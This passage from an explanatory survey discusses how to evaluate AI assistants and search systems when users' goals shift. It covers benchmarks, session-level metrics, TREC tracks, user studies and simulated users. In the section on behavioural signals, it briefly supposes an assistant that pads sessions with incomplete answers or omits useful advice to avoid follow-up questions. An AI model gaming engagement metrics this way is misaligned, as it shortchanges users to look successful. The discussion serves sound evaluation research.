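| Keeps a list, checks proposals against it and learns which questions work | 62.7 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 71.4 | 63.1 → 59.5 |

Asking questions helped most in retail service, where mistakes alter a customer's orders. The most elaborate assistant lost the least in every column, but its list accounts for only part of that advantage. An assistant that kept a list without the other two features did about two points better than one that only asked questions.

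In retail, when an assistant that asked questions failed after the user's goal changed, its final proposal would have satisfied the previous goal nearly three quarters of the time. In online shopping, this was true of only about 8% of such failures, so outdated goals are a much bigger problem in some settings than in others.

The user's personality mattered as much as the assistant's method. On the same retail tasks, the success rate of the assistant that asked questions freely ranged from 41% with a user who avoided firm answers to 77% with one who relied on guidance. An assistant can't work out a goal that the user won't discuss, and real people may be evasive because they haven't decided what they want.

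Zhang, Chao and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a working AI agent platform. Of the sessions on which two language-model judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. That figure includes badly worded and incomplete requests, so it doesn't measure how often people change their goals.

### A destination chosen in advance

The newer benchmarks improve on earlier ones by allowing the question to change, which Bates said would be "unfair" in a retrieval experiment. But in the tests by Tack and colleagues and in IntentFlux, the researchers fix the final goal beforehand, and the script reaches it whatever the assistant says.

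Suppose a tester turned the heat pump conversation into such a script. One assistant mentions insulation in its reply about grants, and another gives only the size of the grant. The scripted householder asks both about the loft and walls at turn 4, and they get the same score if they answer equally well. A real householder with the second assistant might never have asked. These benchmarks measure whether a model follows a change of goal, but they give no credit for prompting a good one. DiscoverLLM does reward a model for prompting new goals, but only those already in its tree.

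Drift-Bench++ comes closer because the assistant's questions can change the simulated user's goal. But the researchers programmed that effect, so it isn't evidence that questions change what real people want. The simulated user also takes its new goal from a prepared set of alternatives, without learning anything that makes the new goal better than the old one.

Working backwards from a finished problem also limits what the early messages can contain. When a simulated user revises a detail, the first value was an error, and one user apologises for swapping two numbers. The householder's first question wasn't an error, and its answer helped them find the next one. Tack and colleagues also let the user switch tasks only after describing the current one in full. But Bates's searchers often leave a question half-formed, and an assistant then has to judge how much of it still matters.

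The tasks have answers that a program can check or a grader can score against a fixed standard. Zhang, Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to highly open-ended tasks, which may not break down into separate conditions. For example, a traveller who asks for "somewhere quieter" can be changing what they want from the whole holiday without replacing any one detail.

A person can also change their goal for a bad reason. If the householder dropped the insulation because they had misread the grant's rules, an assistant that went straight back to pricing heat pumps would pass all of these tests, but a better one would point out the mistake first.

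## Scoring a whole session instead of one answer

Most of these tests score only the last answer, so they give no direct credit for what the householder learned from the first three replies. Researchers who test search engines met the same problem earlier, and since about 2008 they have tried to score whole sessions, including all the queries and results from one stretch of work.

### Why one query is not enough

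People often reword their first query. *Evaluating Multi-Query Sessions* (Kanoulas, Carterette and colleagues, 2011) cites logs from the search engine Excite in which 52% of users did so in 1997 and 45% in 2001.

In their example, a person enters several queries on the same topic. The first ten results for the first query are all irrelevant, while the first five for the second query are all relevant. Someone who reads ten results for the first query finds nothing relevant. Someone who reads one result, rewords the query and reads nine more finds five relevant documents. Both have read ten results from the same search engine, but a test of the first query alone would miss those five documents.

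Kanoulas and colleagues scored sessions by averaging over the routes people might take through the result lists, weighted by how likely each route was. This works because the test fixes the queries in advance, so everyone who rewords the first query enters the same second one. The method is hard to apply to a chat, where each message depends on the reply before it.

### What the Session track found

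The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly NIST event where research groups test their systems on shared tasks called tracks. Its Session track ran from 2010 to 2014. In the first year, each session had two queries, and in 47 of the 136 sessions that the organisers judged, the user's need changed slightly between them. Kanoulas and colleagues left out those 47, about a third of the total, when they tested their own measures for whole sessions, because some of the measures assumed a single need per session. They acknowledge, citing Bates, that needs can change, but they treated them as fixed to keep the problem tractable.

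From 2011, the organisers recorded people searching on set topics. They gave each system a person's earlier queries, results and clicks, and asked it to find results for that person's last query. *Evaluating Retrieval over Sessions*, by Carterette, Clough and colleagues, compares these results with those the same systems found from the last query alone. The comparison uses nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for the first ten results that gives more credit for relevant results near the top.

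When systems used the session history, their scores rose by an average of 0.04 in 2011, 0.05 in 2012 and 2013, and 0.02 in 2014, from averages between 0.14 and 0.30 without it. These figures take each system's best result from attempts with different amounts of history, so they somewhat overstate how much the history helped. Without that selection, the 2011 average rose from 0.302 to at most 0.308.

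On exploratory topics, scores rose by an average of 0.03 when systems used the person's own history, and by a further 0.05 when they could also use other people's sessions on the same topic. That makes sense if people exploring a topic have not yet come across the words they need, but others who searched for it have.

Results varied greatly between people with the same topic. On one topic with five recorded sessions, the history raised one group's score from 0.00 to 0.91 in one session and lowered it from 0.81 to 0.00 in another. A tester who runs one scripted conversation per task could therefore get a very unrepresentative score.

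The track scored only the results for the last query in each session, as Lipani, Carterette and Yilmaz point out in *From a User Model for Query Sessions to Session Rank Biased Precision*. NIST assessors judged the documents against a written topic and couldn't see what the searchers had done. The track showed that earlier queries and clicks can help a system improve its results for the latest query, but it didn't measure how useful a whole session was to the searcher.

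### Session-based discounted cumulative gain

In 2008, Järvelin and colleagues proposed a score for a whole search session. It builds on discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which scores a single result list. A judge rates how much useful information each result contains, which is called its gain. DCG divides the gain of the result at rank r by log₂(r + 1), then adds up the discounted gains. The top result keeps its full gain, since log₂ 2 is 1, and the third keeps half, since log₂ 4 is 2.

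The session version also reduces the value of later queries. In the form that Lipani and colleagues give, it is

sDCG = G₁ / (1 + log_b 1) + G₂ / (1 + log_b 2) + … + G_Q / (1 + log_b Q)

where

- Q is the number of queries in the session,
- G_q is the DCG of the results for the q-th query, and
- b, the base of the logarithm, sets how quickly later queries lose value. A small b represents an impatient user. Researchers often use 4.

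Jiang and Allan explain in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session* that the discount makes results that arrive after more queries worth less because rewording a query takes effort.

We can treat each reply in the heat pump conversation as a list with one result, so G_q is the gain of that reply. A judge could score each reply from 0 to 3 twice, once against the opening question about price and once against the final goal of insulating the loft and walls.

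| Turn | Weight with b = 4 | Gain for the opening question | Gain for the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price of a heat pump | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Price with poor insulation | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Grants | 0.56 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Insulating the loft and walls | 0.50 | 0 | 3 |
| Total without the discount | | 4 | 6 |
| Total with the discount | | 3.67 | 3.28 |

The replies are the same in both columns. Without the discount, the conversation scores higher when the judge uses the final goal. The discount makes it score higher with the opening question instead, because most of the help with insulation came late.

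This could change which assistant scores higher in a test. A second assistant might give the same price information but never mention insulation, so its user would still want a heat pump at the end. If the judge uses each person's final goal, the second assistant scores 3.67, while the first, which led to a better plan, scores 3.28. The scale also treats a 3 for a price and a 3 for insulation advice as equal, although one may save the householder far more money.

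#### How much to discount

The reversal depends on the exact discount. Jiang and Allan use a gentler version, which divides by log₄(q + 3). It gives 3.86 for the opening question and 4.55 for the final goal, so the order doesn't reverse.

Lipani and colleagues base their discount on a model of behaviour instead. After each result, the person reads on, rewords the query or leaves, and a result's weight is the probability that the person gets that far. With one reply per turn, the weight at turn q is p^(q − 1), where p is the probability of carrying on after each reply. If p is 0.8, the heat pump totals are 3.80 for the opening question and 3.62 for the final goal. If p is 0.9, they are 3.90 and 4.71. (The full measure multiplies both totals by 1 − p, which doesn't affect their order.)

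This kind of weight helps predict how well a design will serve many people, some of whom will leave early. It makes less sense for a recorded conversation, because the householder did reach turn 4. A tester could still apply a discount because the assistant might have mentioned insulation sooner, but that would be a penalty for delay, and the tester should state and justify its size.

Jiang and Allan compared several measures with people's own ratings of how well they had done, using 80 sessions from 20 people. Session-based DCG had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.01), with or without its discount. It mostly added up gains, so it rose with the number of queries, but people who entered more queries tended to rate their performance lower. Dividing it by the number of queries raised the correlation to 0.40. The correlation was 0.37 for the score of the last query alone, 0.35 for the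 worst query and 0.27 for the best.

That is some evidence that people remember where a search ended and where it went badly. But 80 sessions are too few to choose between measures with such similar correlations. The ratings also measure how people felt about their search, which can differ from how much it helped them.

#### Whose goal, and when?

The goal that the tester scores the session against matters more than the discount. In the Session track, that goal was the topic as an assessor understood it. A tester of assistants could instead ask the person what their goal is, but would still have to choose when to ask.

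Judging a session by the user's opening goal gives the assistant no credit for helping to improve that goal. Mo, Mao and colleagues (2024) call support for "information goal evolution" the core function of conversational search in *A Survey of Conversational Search*, so this rule would leave out much of what such a system is for. Judging by the final goal gives no credit to the reply at turn 1, even though its explanation of heat loss started the change in goal. It can also reward an assistant for steering people towards questions it answers well.

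Another option is to judge each reply by what the person wanted at that moment. All four replies might then get a 3, but the remark about insulation at turn 3 would get no extra credit. The conversation would score the same as four unrelated lookups, and asking more questions would always raise the total.

Session-based DCG therefore carries over to assistants only if testers decide beforehand whose goal counts and at which moment. When the person has a stable larger task, such as heating the house cheaply, testers can reasonably score against that task, because it covers both the heat pump and the insulation. Otherwise, they can report separate scores for the opening and final goals. If the assistants rank differently under the two goals, a single ranking would be misleading.

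### Counting rounds, reading and clicks

TREC's Dynamic Domain track, which ran from 2015 to 2017, scored how quickly a system covered a subject in professional searches, such as finding earlier inventions that bear on a patent application. In the procedure described in *TREC 2015 Dynamic Domain Track Overview* (Yang, Frank and Soboroff, 2015), a system received a query of two to four words and returned up to five documents. A simulated user then marked the relevant passages, rated them and showed which part of the topic each one covered. The system returned another five documents, and this cycle repeated until the system ended the search.

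The simulated user never reworded its request. NIST assessors had divided every topic into parts beforehand, usually five or six, and the systems were not given the number. The track therefore tested whether a system could uncover a goal that was unstated but already fully defined.

Its main measure, the Cube Test, is the total gain divided by the number of rounds. For each part of the topic that a document covers, it adds

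θ × 0.5ⁿ × rel

to the gain. Here θ is the part's share of the whole topic, n is the number of earlier documents relevant to the same part, and rel is the document's relevance to it, from 0 to 1. Once the relevance of the documents on one part adds up to 5, more documents on it add nothing.

Suppose the householder's task has four equal parts: pump prices, grants, insulation and running costs. The first fully relevant document on grants adds 0.25, and a second adds 0.125. With one document per round, two documents on grants score 0.375 / 2, or about 0.19, while one on grants and one on insulation score 0.5 / 2, or 0.25.

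*TREC 2016 Dynamic Domain Track Overview* (Yang and Soboroff, 2016) reports that scores fell from round to round for almost all systems. The later documents may still have been useful, because the score is an average, which falls whenever the newest round adds less than the average so far. A system that covered one new part of the householder's task in every round would only keep its score steady.

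This is the patch rule without travel time, so if gains shrink from the start, it is best to stop after the first round. In the heat pump conversation, the average gain per turn falls from 3 to 1 if the judge scores turns against the opening question, but rises from 0 to 1.5 if the judge scores them against the final goal. A system that stopped when its average was highest would stop after turn 1 in the first case and after turn 4 in the second.

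Systems in the track were supposed to make that decision themselves, but few of the 2016 entries seriously attempted it. Yang and Soboroff say it requires estimating the user's satisfaction, which they call very challenging. Finding the documents was also hard. One team used the answer key to remove irrelevant documents from its results, to show what was possible, and the best automatic system scored far below that.

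A round is also a poor unit of effort for an assistant, because the track allowed only five documents per round, while an assistant could put everything it knows into one long reply that counts as a single round. Yang, Tang and Soboroff (2017), in *TREC 2017 Dynamic Domain Track Overview*, report that the track also used session-based DCG and a measure called Expected Utility. The track's guidelines (TREC, 2017) describe a measure that subtracts the total length of the documents from their total relevance. DiscoverLLM's training reward penalises long replies in a similar way.

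In *Evaluating Advanced Search Interfaces using Established Information-Seeking Models*, Wilson, schraefel and White (2007) counted the mental and physical moves people need to carry out 32 search tactics with each feature of an interface. Bates had defined the tactics, which include surveying the options and checking earlier decisions. A tactic that takes one move scores 1, and one that takes four scores 0.25. All three browsing tools they compared did well on surveying because their menus show the options from the start.

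The method needs no participants, but it assumes that people make the best possible moves. A chat box might score well on nearly every tactic, since users can ask for almost anything in one message. The score wouldn't reflect how hard it is for a newcomer to think of that message.

### Repeated facts and wrong ones

Nugget measures count distinct pieces of information, such as the fact that a better-insulated house can use a smaller heat pump. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2008) based a version of nDCG on this idea. Its example is the query "UPS", which could refer to a parcel company, a backup power supply or the University of Puget Sound. Ten excellent pages about the parcel company would score highly on an ordinary relevance measure but be useless to anyone who wanted the university.

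Nuggets suit generated answers because a judge can check whether a new reply contains a fact, however the fact is worded. DiscoverLLM's reward counts goals in the same way. But someone still has to decide which facts or goals to list. A list for the householder's opening question might contain six facts about prices and none about insulation.

The measures differ in how they treat repetition and mistakes.

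| Measure | When information is repeated | When a statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Session-based DCG | Gives credit again | Gives no credit, but takes none away |
| Cube Test | Halves the credit each time the same part of a topic comes up | Gives no credit, but takes none away |
| Nugget count | Counts a fact once, or gives less credit for repeats | Takes nothing away unless the judge adds a penalty |
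| Relevance minus length | Charges for the extra reading | Charges for reading the mistake, but not for finding it |
| Time to reach a correct result | Charges for the extra reading | Charges for finding and fixing the mistake, if someone checks |

Session-based DCG counts repeats because, as Kanoulas and colleagues report, searchers in an earlier study overlooked useful documents the first time and recognised them in later results. The householder could likewise skim past insulation in the first reply and notice it in the third. In their own measures, Kanoulas and colleagues neither add nor subtract credit for repeats.

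The Cube Test is less precise than a nugget count because it halves the credit for a second document on grants even if everything in that document is new.

Mistakes are a bigger problem for assistants. Suppose one reply about grants contains four correct facts and a wrong income limit, while another contains three correct facts and no mistakes. A plain nugget count scores the first reply higher, by 4 to 3. But the householder may spend twenty minutes finding the error, or miss it and apply for a grant they can't get.

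Subtracting a point for each wrong statement would help, but it would penalize a wrong brand name as much as a wrong income limit, which matters far more. Measuring time accounts for the work of checking only if people check. Someone who accepts the wrong limit finishes sooner and looks more efficient. A tester who measures time should therefore also have an expert inspect the final result, and add the time needed to correct it.

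### Search as a series of decisions

*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* puts many of these measures into one formula. It covers systems in which a language model searches repeatedly on its own, as "deep research" tools do before they write a report. At each step, the system either reads the next document in a list it already has or creates a new list, usually by writing a new query. Each step yields one document and a reward, and the total score is

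w(1)r₁ + w(2)r₂ + w(3)r₃ + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and w(t) is the weight of that step. A weight of 1 / log₂(t + 1) gives ordinary DCG. A weight of 1 up to a fixed number of documents and 0 afterwards gives the number of relevant documents found within a reading budget. The reward can be the relevance of a document or the number of new nuggets in it. The discounted totals for the heat pump conversation have the same form, with one reply per step.

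The researchers tested four strategies with four retrieval methods, using GPT-4o-mini to judge documents and GPT-5 to write queries. Each system could read as many documents as there were known relevant ones for the query, and its score was the share of those relevant documents it found. One strategy read down a single list. Another wrote several queries at the start and favoured whichever lists were producing relevant documents. The other two wrote new queries as they went, one with a limit on the number of queries and one without. The one without a limit abandoned a list after five irrelevant documents, much like the simple rule that would have helped players in the fishing game.

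Writing several queries at the start and retrieving documents with a method called SPLADE gave the best overall result, clearly beating every strategy that used BM25, an older method that matches words. In a second test, systems stopped only after 20, 30 or 50 irrelevant documents in a row. Systems that wrote their queries at the start again found the most with every retrieval method, though they also read more documents. Systems that wrote queries along the way found more than those that read a single list, but they read less efficiently than those that wrote all their queries at the start.

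The systems that adapted as they read did worse than the one that planned ahead, but the original query never changed, and the reward was always relevance to it. Reading could therefore help a system find better words, but not a better goal. The experiment is good evidence about finding many documents on a fixed subject, but it is weak evidence against berrypicking, where the search changes direction.

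The formula could handle a changing goal if the reward at each step depended on what the person wanted at that point. Testers would still have to find out what the person wanted, and choose whether to score against the opening, current or final goal.

### Can behaviour stand in for success?

Companies have records of millions of conversations and can't ask a judge to score them all. Long sessions, clicks and the absence of a follow-up are ambiguous signs of success because each has several possible explanations.

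| Signal | If things went well | If they went badly |
|---|---|---|
| A long session | The person found more to explore | The person had to keep correcting the assistant |
| A click on a source | The reply made the person curious | The person doubted the reply |
| No follow-up | The person had what they needed | The person gave up, or didn't know what was missing |

In Jiang and Allan's study, people who entered more queries tended to rate their performance lower and the task as harder, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 and 0.31). A long session was therefore only a weak sign of trouble. The tasks lasted about ten minutes, so the study can't show what session length means when people choose how long to continue.

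Clicks can still help a system guess what someone wants. In the 2012 Session track, average scores rose from 0.185 with the last query alone to 0.195 after adding earlier queries, 0.214 after adding their results, and 0.230 after adding clicks and reading times. But people click before they have read the page, so a click shows that a result looked promising, not that it was useful.

A user's silence is the hardest signal to interpret. Kanoulas et al. and Lipani et al. both allow for people leaving a search because they are satisfied or because they are frustrated. Self-contained chat sessions have the same ambiguity, and a householder who stopped after getting an exact price might even say they were satisfied.

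Using these signals as targets would make the problem worse. An assistant that aimed for long sessions could score well by giving incomplete answers. One that aimed to avoid follow-ups would have a reason to leave out the remark about insulation, because it prompted another question.

What a follow-up message says is more informative than whether one was sent. Four messages that repeat the same request suggest a problem, while four that each use something from the previous reply suggest progress, though possibly towards a bad plan. A company could ask a random sample of people what they had wanted, what they did with the answer and whether it worked, waiting some weeks if necessary. It could then check whether any pattern in the logs predicts these survey responses before using that pattern to score everyone else's sessions.

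## Testing with real people and with simulated ones

A survey like that covers only the tasks people happened to bring. To compare assistants on the same open-ended task, researchers have to set the task themselves and either recruit people to do it or use a simulated user.

### How a user study works

Researchers who study search usually go through the same steps:

1. They write a short story that gives participants a reason to look for something, without telling them what to type. The information scientist Pia Borlund called this a simulated work task.
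2. They choose the systems to compare, for example an assistant that asks questions and one that doesn't.
3. If everyone uses every system, they vary the order of systems and tasks, so that practice and tiredness don't favour one system.
4. They record what participants type, open and read.
5. They measure the outcome, such as the quality of a plan, and ask participants about the experience.

The story replaces the written topic of a test collection. All participants read the same story, so the results are comparable, but two people can want different things after reading it. Borlund also advised researchers to have participants search for something they really need, to check whether they behave the same way as they do with the story.

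In practice, user studies of exploratory search have been weakest in their choice of participants and search tasks. *Unexplored Frontiers* (Medlar, Kotkov and Głowacka, 2023) reviewed 172 articles from 2010 to 2021 that reported such studies. Three quarters of the studies used only students and other academics, and about a fifth involved searching scientific literature, mostly in computer science. Researchers also tended to test systems they had built themselves, and 113 of the 174 systems in the review appeared in only one article. Such studies can show that a new tool beat its own baseline, but they provide little evidence of how it would compare with other researchers' tools or whether it would help people outside academia.

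### Writing a task that people will explore

Barbara Wildemuth and Luanne Freund, who ran a project to collect the search tasks that researchers assign in studies, looked at which features of a task make people explore. According to Medlar and colleagues' summary of their analysis, exploratory tasks involve learning or investigating, have a broad or underspecified description, and leave the person uncertain about the topic or the result. They also have several sides and more than one acceptable result, are "not too easy", and may take several sessions.

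Bill Kules and Robert Capra give similar criteria in *Information Seeking Support Systems* (2009), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. They add that the story needs enough detail for participants to imagine themselves in it. In their example, based on a topic from a library catalogue's query logs, a student has to write a paper on some aspect of the US feminist movement but hasn't chosen a topic. Participants use the catalogue to find two possible topics and three books on each.

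That task makes people browse when they use a library catalogue, but a participant with an assistant can paste in the whole story and get two topics and six books in one reply. The task asks for a fixed number of topics and books to give participants some direction, but this also specifies exactly what the assistant should produce. Researchers who reuse old tasks with assistants may therefore find that nobody explores, and wrongly blame the assistant.

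The following task tries to avoid this:

> You have just moved into an old house that is cold in winter and expensive to heat. You have some savings and want to do something about it before next winter, but you haven't decided what. Use the assistant for as long as you find it useful. Afterwards, you will explain to the person you live with what you would do and why, and what you are still unsure about.

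The story doesn't mention heat pumps or insulation, so participants have to discover the options. They also have to explain their choice aloud, which is hard if they haven't understood the text they're relying on. The researcher should read the story out or print it on paper, so that nobody can paste it into the chat. Recruiting people with cold houses and letting them ask about their own would be better still.

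A flawed version would be:

> You have just moved into an old house and want to install a heat pump. Use the assistant to find out what one costs for a three-bedroom house, and list three grants that could help you pay for it.

This looks like a realistic piece of research, but the researcher has already made the decision participants were supposed to explore. Someone who starts to wonder about insulation has to ignore the thought to finish the task. The researcher would then see short, efficient conversations and no changes of goal.

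A pilot can catch this kind of mistake. The task is too close to a lookup if one message to the assistant produces an acceptable result, or if every participant ends up with nearly the same plan.

### What to measure

By 2006, researchers had built many tools for exploratory search but had no agreed way to evaluate them. *Exploratory search systems workshop* (Marchionini, 2006), the call for papers for a meeting at the SIGIR retrieval conference, described evaluation as "arguably the single most pressing issue" in developing such systems. The organisers wanted to define new measures and establish what these systems should do well, and they invited work on learning, field studies, logs and simulated searchers. A year later, the organisers of another workshop were still asking how to evaluate rates of learning and discovery, and the quality of people's plans and decisions (*Exploratory Search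 and HCI*, ACM SIGCHI, 2007).

In the NSF report, Diane Kelly, Susan Dumais and Jan Pedersen argued that standard measures have problems beyond scoring one query at a time. A document can be on the right topic and still not help the reader. Someone who is keeping up an interest may never finish searching, so a tester can't simply check whether they found the answer. Kelly and colleagues wanted measures of learning, confidence, engagement and emotion alongside performance.

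In their 2009 book on exploratory search, Ryen White and Resa Roth recommended a similar set of measures: engagement and enjoyment, how new the information was to the person, task success, task time, and learning. These can all be used with assistants, but none of them records whether the person's goal changed, which makes them hard to interpret. If a householder spends forty minutes and never finds the price of a heat pump, the session scores badly on task success and task time. That score is fair if they still want a heat pump, but misleading if they now have a good plan for the loft instead.

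The simplest remedy is to ask people what they want. Kelly and colleagues suggested collecting people's goals and needs at various points to make sense of the logs. A researcher could ask participants before the first message, partway through, and at the end to write one sentence about their goal. *ThoughtTrace* raises the concern that people may stick to a goal once they have written it down, so some participants should answer only at the end.

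Researchers also have to decide when a search has ended. In a study in the ACM SIGCHI proceedings, Abraham, Petre and Sharp watched nine computing PhD students search for material for their own research while thinking aloud. The students first judged on screen whether a source looked useful. They then typically read it more closely on paper to work out how it fitted what they already knew, and many preferred to save up a batch of sources before doing so. A tester who stopped at the last query would have recorded which sources looked useful, but not which ones the students found useful after reading them closely. Testers of AI assistants face the same problem when someone copies a reply into a document and reads it properly the next day.

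#### Questionnaires

Researchers often measure experience with standard questionnaires. On the NASA Task Load Index, one of the best known, people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Questionnaires based on Heather O'Brien's work on engagement ask, for example, how absorbed people were and whether the experience was worthwhile.

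Such questionnaires are inexpensive and let researchers compare studies that use the same questions. Medlar and colleagues found that exploratory search researchers rarely used validated questionnaires, which have been tested to see whether they measure what they are supposed to.

Averaging the answers can hide changes that cancel out. If mental demand falls from 5 to 3 because the assistant does the reading, and frustration rises from 3 to 5 because it keeps misunderstanding the user, the average workload score stays the same. Physical demand hardly varies between two chat windows, so including it in the average mostly dilutes any difference between them.

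A low workload is also ambiguous when the task is to learn something, because the assistant may have removed either pointless effort or the effort of thinking the subject through. Fluent text adds to the problem, since people who read a clear explanation may feel they have understood it and say they did well. In an experiment described earlier, undergraduates felt more engaged when they used ChatGPT but then did worse on a test.

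So researchers should compare people's confidence with their correctness instead of reporting confidence as a benefit. They could ask the householder to state five things they learned and say how sure they are of each, then have a heating engineer mark the answers. If people are right about only 60% of the statements they call 90% certain, the assistant has left them overconfident.

### A user study of an assistant: ConSearcher

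*ConSearcher* shows the whole method applied to an assistant. Its designers wanted to help people learn from online communities, such as Reddit's forum on travel in Japan, without reducing everyone's experiences to one summary. They first watched ten people use an ordinary chat tool that answered from the forum's posts. Seven had trouble thinking of questions. Several got ideas by reading the posts. One read about somebody's trip and became interested in Japanese tea culture, and another read about a bad experience of doing a PhD and realised they should consider the pressure.

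The system they then built creates two kinds of fictional forum members from real posts and comments. "Seekers" have interests like the user's and show the user questions they might ask. "Providers" answer from a particular background, such as an anime filmmaker's.

Twenty-seven people tried three versions: chat alone, chat with seekers, and the full system with seekers and providers. All three had a map of factors to consider. Each person spent 30 to 40 minutes on each of three tasks, using a different version for each. The tasks were planning a trip to Japan, working out how to combine digital and traditional education, and considering whether to do a PhD. The designers varied the order with a Latin square, so that each item appeared equally often in each position. Nobody repeated a task, since they would already have known a lot about it the second time.

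After each task, participants said aloud what they had learned. Two of the designers counted the "meaningful points", which had to be relevant to the task and connected to the participant's own situation. For example, it would count if a participant said that online study needs self-discipline and that they have enough of it, but "I consider the scenery and the food" would not count.

| Average result | Chat alone | Chat with seekers | Full system |
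|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful points | 5.19 | 5.11 | 6.48 |
| Satisfaction with the information, out of 7 | 5.30 | 4.70 | 5.59 |
| Engagement, out of 7 | 4.97 | 5.02 | 5.62 |
| Clicks on sources | 5.67 | 3.85 | 2.67 |

People recalled significantly more points with the full system than with either of the other versions, and were more engaged. They were significantly more satisfied with it than with the seekers-only version, but not significantly more than with chat alone. Workload differed slightly across the three versions, though no two differed significantly.

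Counting points suits an open-ended task, because participants get credit for whatever direction they took. The providers seem to have made the difference in the full system. Adjusting a fictional seeker to match themselves also gave people practice at describing their own situation, but the seekers-only version gave them the same practice, and they recalled no more with it than with chat alone. It is unknown whether providers would help without seekers, because the system needs seekers to generate providers and no version had providers alone.

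When everyone uses all three versions, habits learned with one can carry over to another. For example, someone who has learned to think in terms of "what would a budget traveller ask?" can keep doing so with plain chat. The designers tested for order effects and found them in only 2 of 40 analyses, which is about what chance would produce at the usual significance threshold. With 27 people, they could have missed a modest effect, but a large one is unlikely.

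The study's biggest gap is that its designers didn't check whether the points people recalled were true. They also couldn't tell which points came from forum posts and which came from a part of the reply that the language model had written without using the posts. A participant who learned six things, two of them false, would have scored higher than one who learned five true ones. This is more worrying because people with the full system clicked on the original posts less than half as often.

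The clicks also matter for how people's goals change. In the ten-person study, real posts had given people new interests, so a system that keeps people away from posts could leave them with fewer new interests, though its providers could also give them more. One participant said that talking to a fictional schoolteacher had shown her things she had overlooked. The designers didn't record what people wanted before and after each task, so we can't tell from the study which effect was larger.

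The study also doesn't compare the assistant with ordinary forum search. The participants were aged 19 to 29, were recruited at or through one university, and all used conversational search at least weekly. They read posts in English and reported what they had learned in Chinese. The result is good evidence that providers help people like these in a single session, and a reason to test the idea on others.

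### Simulated users

The participants in that study spent about 81 hours in total and received about $570. The payments were modest, but the designers also had to supervise every session, replay the recordings and code 81 spoken summaries. If they changed the system the following week, they would have to start again with new people.

Testing with simulated users avoids most of that work. Retrieval researchers have long simulated users with programs that follow fixed rules, such as reading down a list, clicking on relevant results with a certain probability and giving up after several bad ones. The simulated user in TREC's Dynamic Domain track marked relevant passages but never wrote a message. Language models can now write the messages too, so a simulated user can hold a conversation with any assistant.

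The easiest way to build a simulated user is to give a language model a goal and tell it to act like a person who has that goal. But language models are trained to be helpful and clear, so the simulated user is likely to be helpful and clear too. Because its instructions contain the complete goal, it can answer every question precisely, patiently and in full sentences. It may volunteer details that a real person wouldn't have thought of. An assistant tested this way would seem better at understanding people than it is.

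Zhang and colleagues limited this problem in Drift-Bench++, their benchmark in which goals can change without announcement. Programmed rules, not the language model, determine what the simulated user reveals, when it loses patience and whether its goal changes. The language model only identifies which requirement a question is about and puts the permitted answer into words. The rules also differ between five decision-making styles taken from psychology: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous, so an avoidant user behaves differently from the others and doesn't just sound hesitant.

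This makes the simulated user more consistent and less likely to give the goal away. Whether it is realistic depends on the rules. The decision-making styles come from research on people, but somebody had to choose how patient an avoidant person is and how likely a question is to change their mind.

#### Behaviour or only rankings?

A simulated user can be valid in two senses. It can behave as real people do, with similar messages, misunderstandings, changes of goal and reasons for stopping. Or it can merely rank assistants in the same order as real people would. Voorhees defended test collections as valid in the second sense.

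Suppose real people complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks with assistants A, B and C, while a simulated user completes 90%, 80% and 70%. The simulated user succeeds far too often, but its results rank the assistants correctly. They are enough for choosing an assistant, but not for telling customers how often it will work.

Simulated users are often wrong in ways that favour one kind of assistant. A simulated user that always has an answer, like CollabLLM's, favours assistants that ask questions, while one that can't answer open questions, like DiscoverLLM's, favours assistants that show options. Which assistant does better then depends largely on what the designers assumed people can say.

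Two of the training methods described earlier were tested both in simulation and with people, which gives some idea of how well rankings carry over. CollabLLM and DiscoverLLM each beat the untrained model in both settings. Qwen instructed to help users discover their goals did better than plain Qwen at creative writing in simulation, but got fewer high ratings from people.

That reversal is small enough to be chance, and discovering goals is not the same as being satisfied. But it may also have occurred because some people felt the instructed version wasted their time, whereas the simulated user lost nothing by answering another question.

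Before relying on a simulated user, researchers can compare it with real people. They would give a few dozen people and the program the same tasks and the same assistants, then compare how much of the goal each reveals in the first message, how often each fails to answer a question, how many turns pass before each gives up, and how often each changes direction. They should also check whether the assistants rank in the same order with the program as with people. The assistants in this check should differ in the same way as those in the later test, because a program that correctly ranks a strong model above a weak one may still fail to rank two equally strong models that differ in how many questions they ask.

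#### Shared conversations

A shared task lets many groups test assistants on the same material. TREC's Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT), which began in 2023, covers conversations in which the right answer depends on the person. The organisers write conversations in advance and supply short statements about each user, such as a dietary restriction. A system has to select the statements that matter for the current message, find suitable passages and write a reply. This improves on test collections with one list of relevant documents per topic, because two people asking about the same topic can need different answers.

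But in these written conversations, the user's next message is the same no matter what the system replies. The format tests how well a system uses what it knows about a person, and it makes repeated comparisons easy. Like the scripted benchmarks, it can't test whether a reply led the person in a better direction.

### Diaries and longer studies

Most user studies last an hour or two, while someone may take months to decide how to heat a house. Kelly and colleagues argued in the NSF report that open-ended tasks should be studied over longer periods, because they may have no obvious end and people fit them around other activities. They accepted that such studies take more time and give researchers less experimental control.

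In a diary study, participants write a short entry whenever they return to the task. The householder could note what they are trying to do now, what made them think of it, and which sources they used. After six weeks, the entries might show that a neighbour suggested insulating first and the assistant only helped with the details, whereas someone reading only the chat log would credit the assistant with both.

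Logs can fill in what people forget to write down. Kelly and colleagues distinguish logs kept by a search service, which stop when the person leaves the site, from logs kept in the person's browser, which cover more but mix the task with everything else the person does there. Diary entries help separate the task from the other activity because they record what the person was doing at the time.

Longer studies can also follow up on the result. A researcher who visits in the spring can look at the heating bills and see whether the householder insulated the loft.

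But the eight-day nutrition study, which required a daily diary entry, lost more than half of its participants. Asking for an entry only when something changes would be less of a burden, but people may then forget to report small changes. Keeping a diary may also make people more reflective. And unless the researcher assigns assistants at random, a diary can describe how goals changed but can't show that the assistant changed them.

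### Choosing between them

| | Laboratory study | Simulated user | Diary or long-term study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing one more version | High, because it needs new people or more sessions | Low | Very high |
| Repeatability | Moderate, since people differ | High, if the model and settings stay the same | Low |
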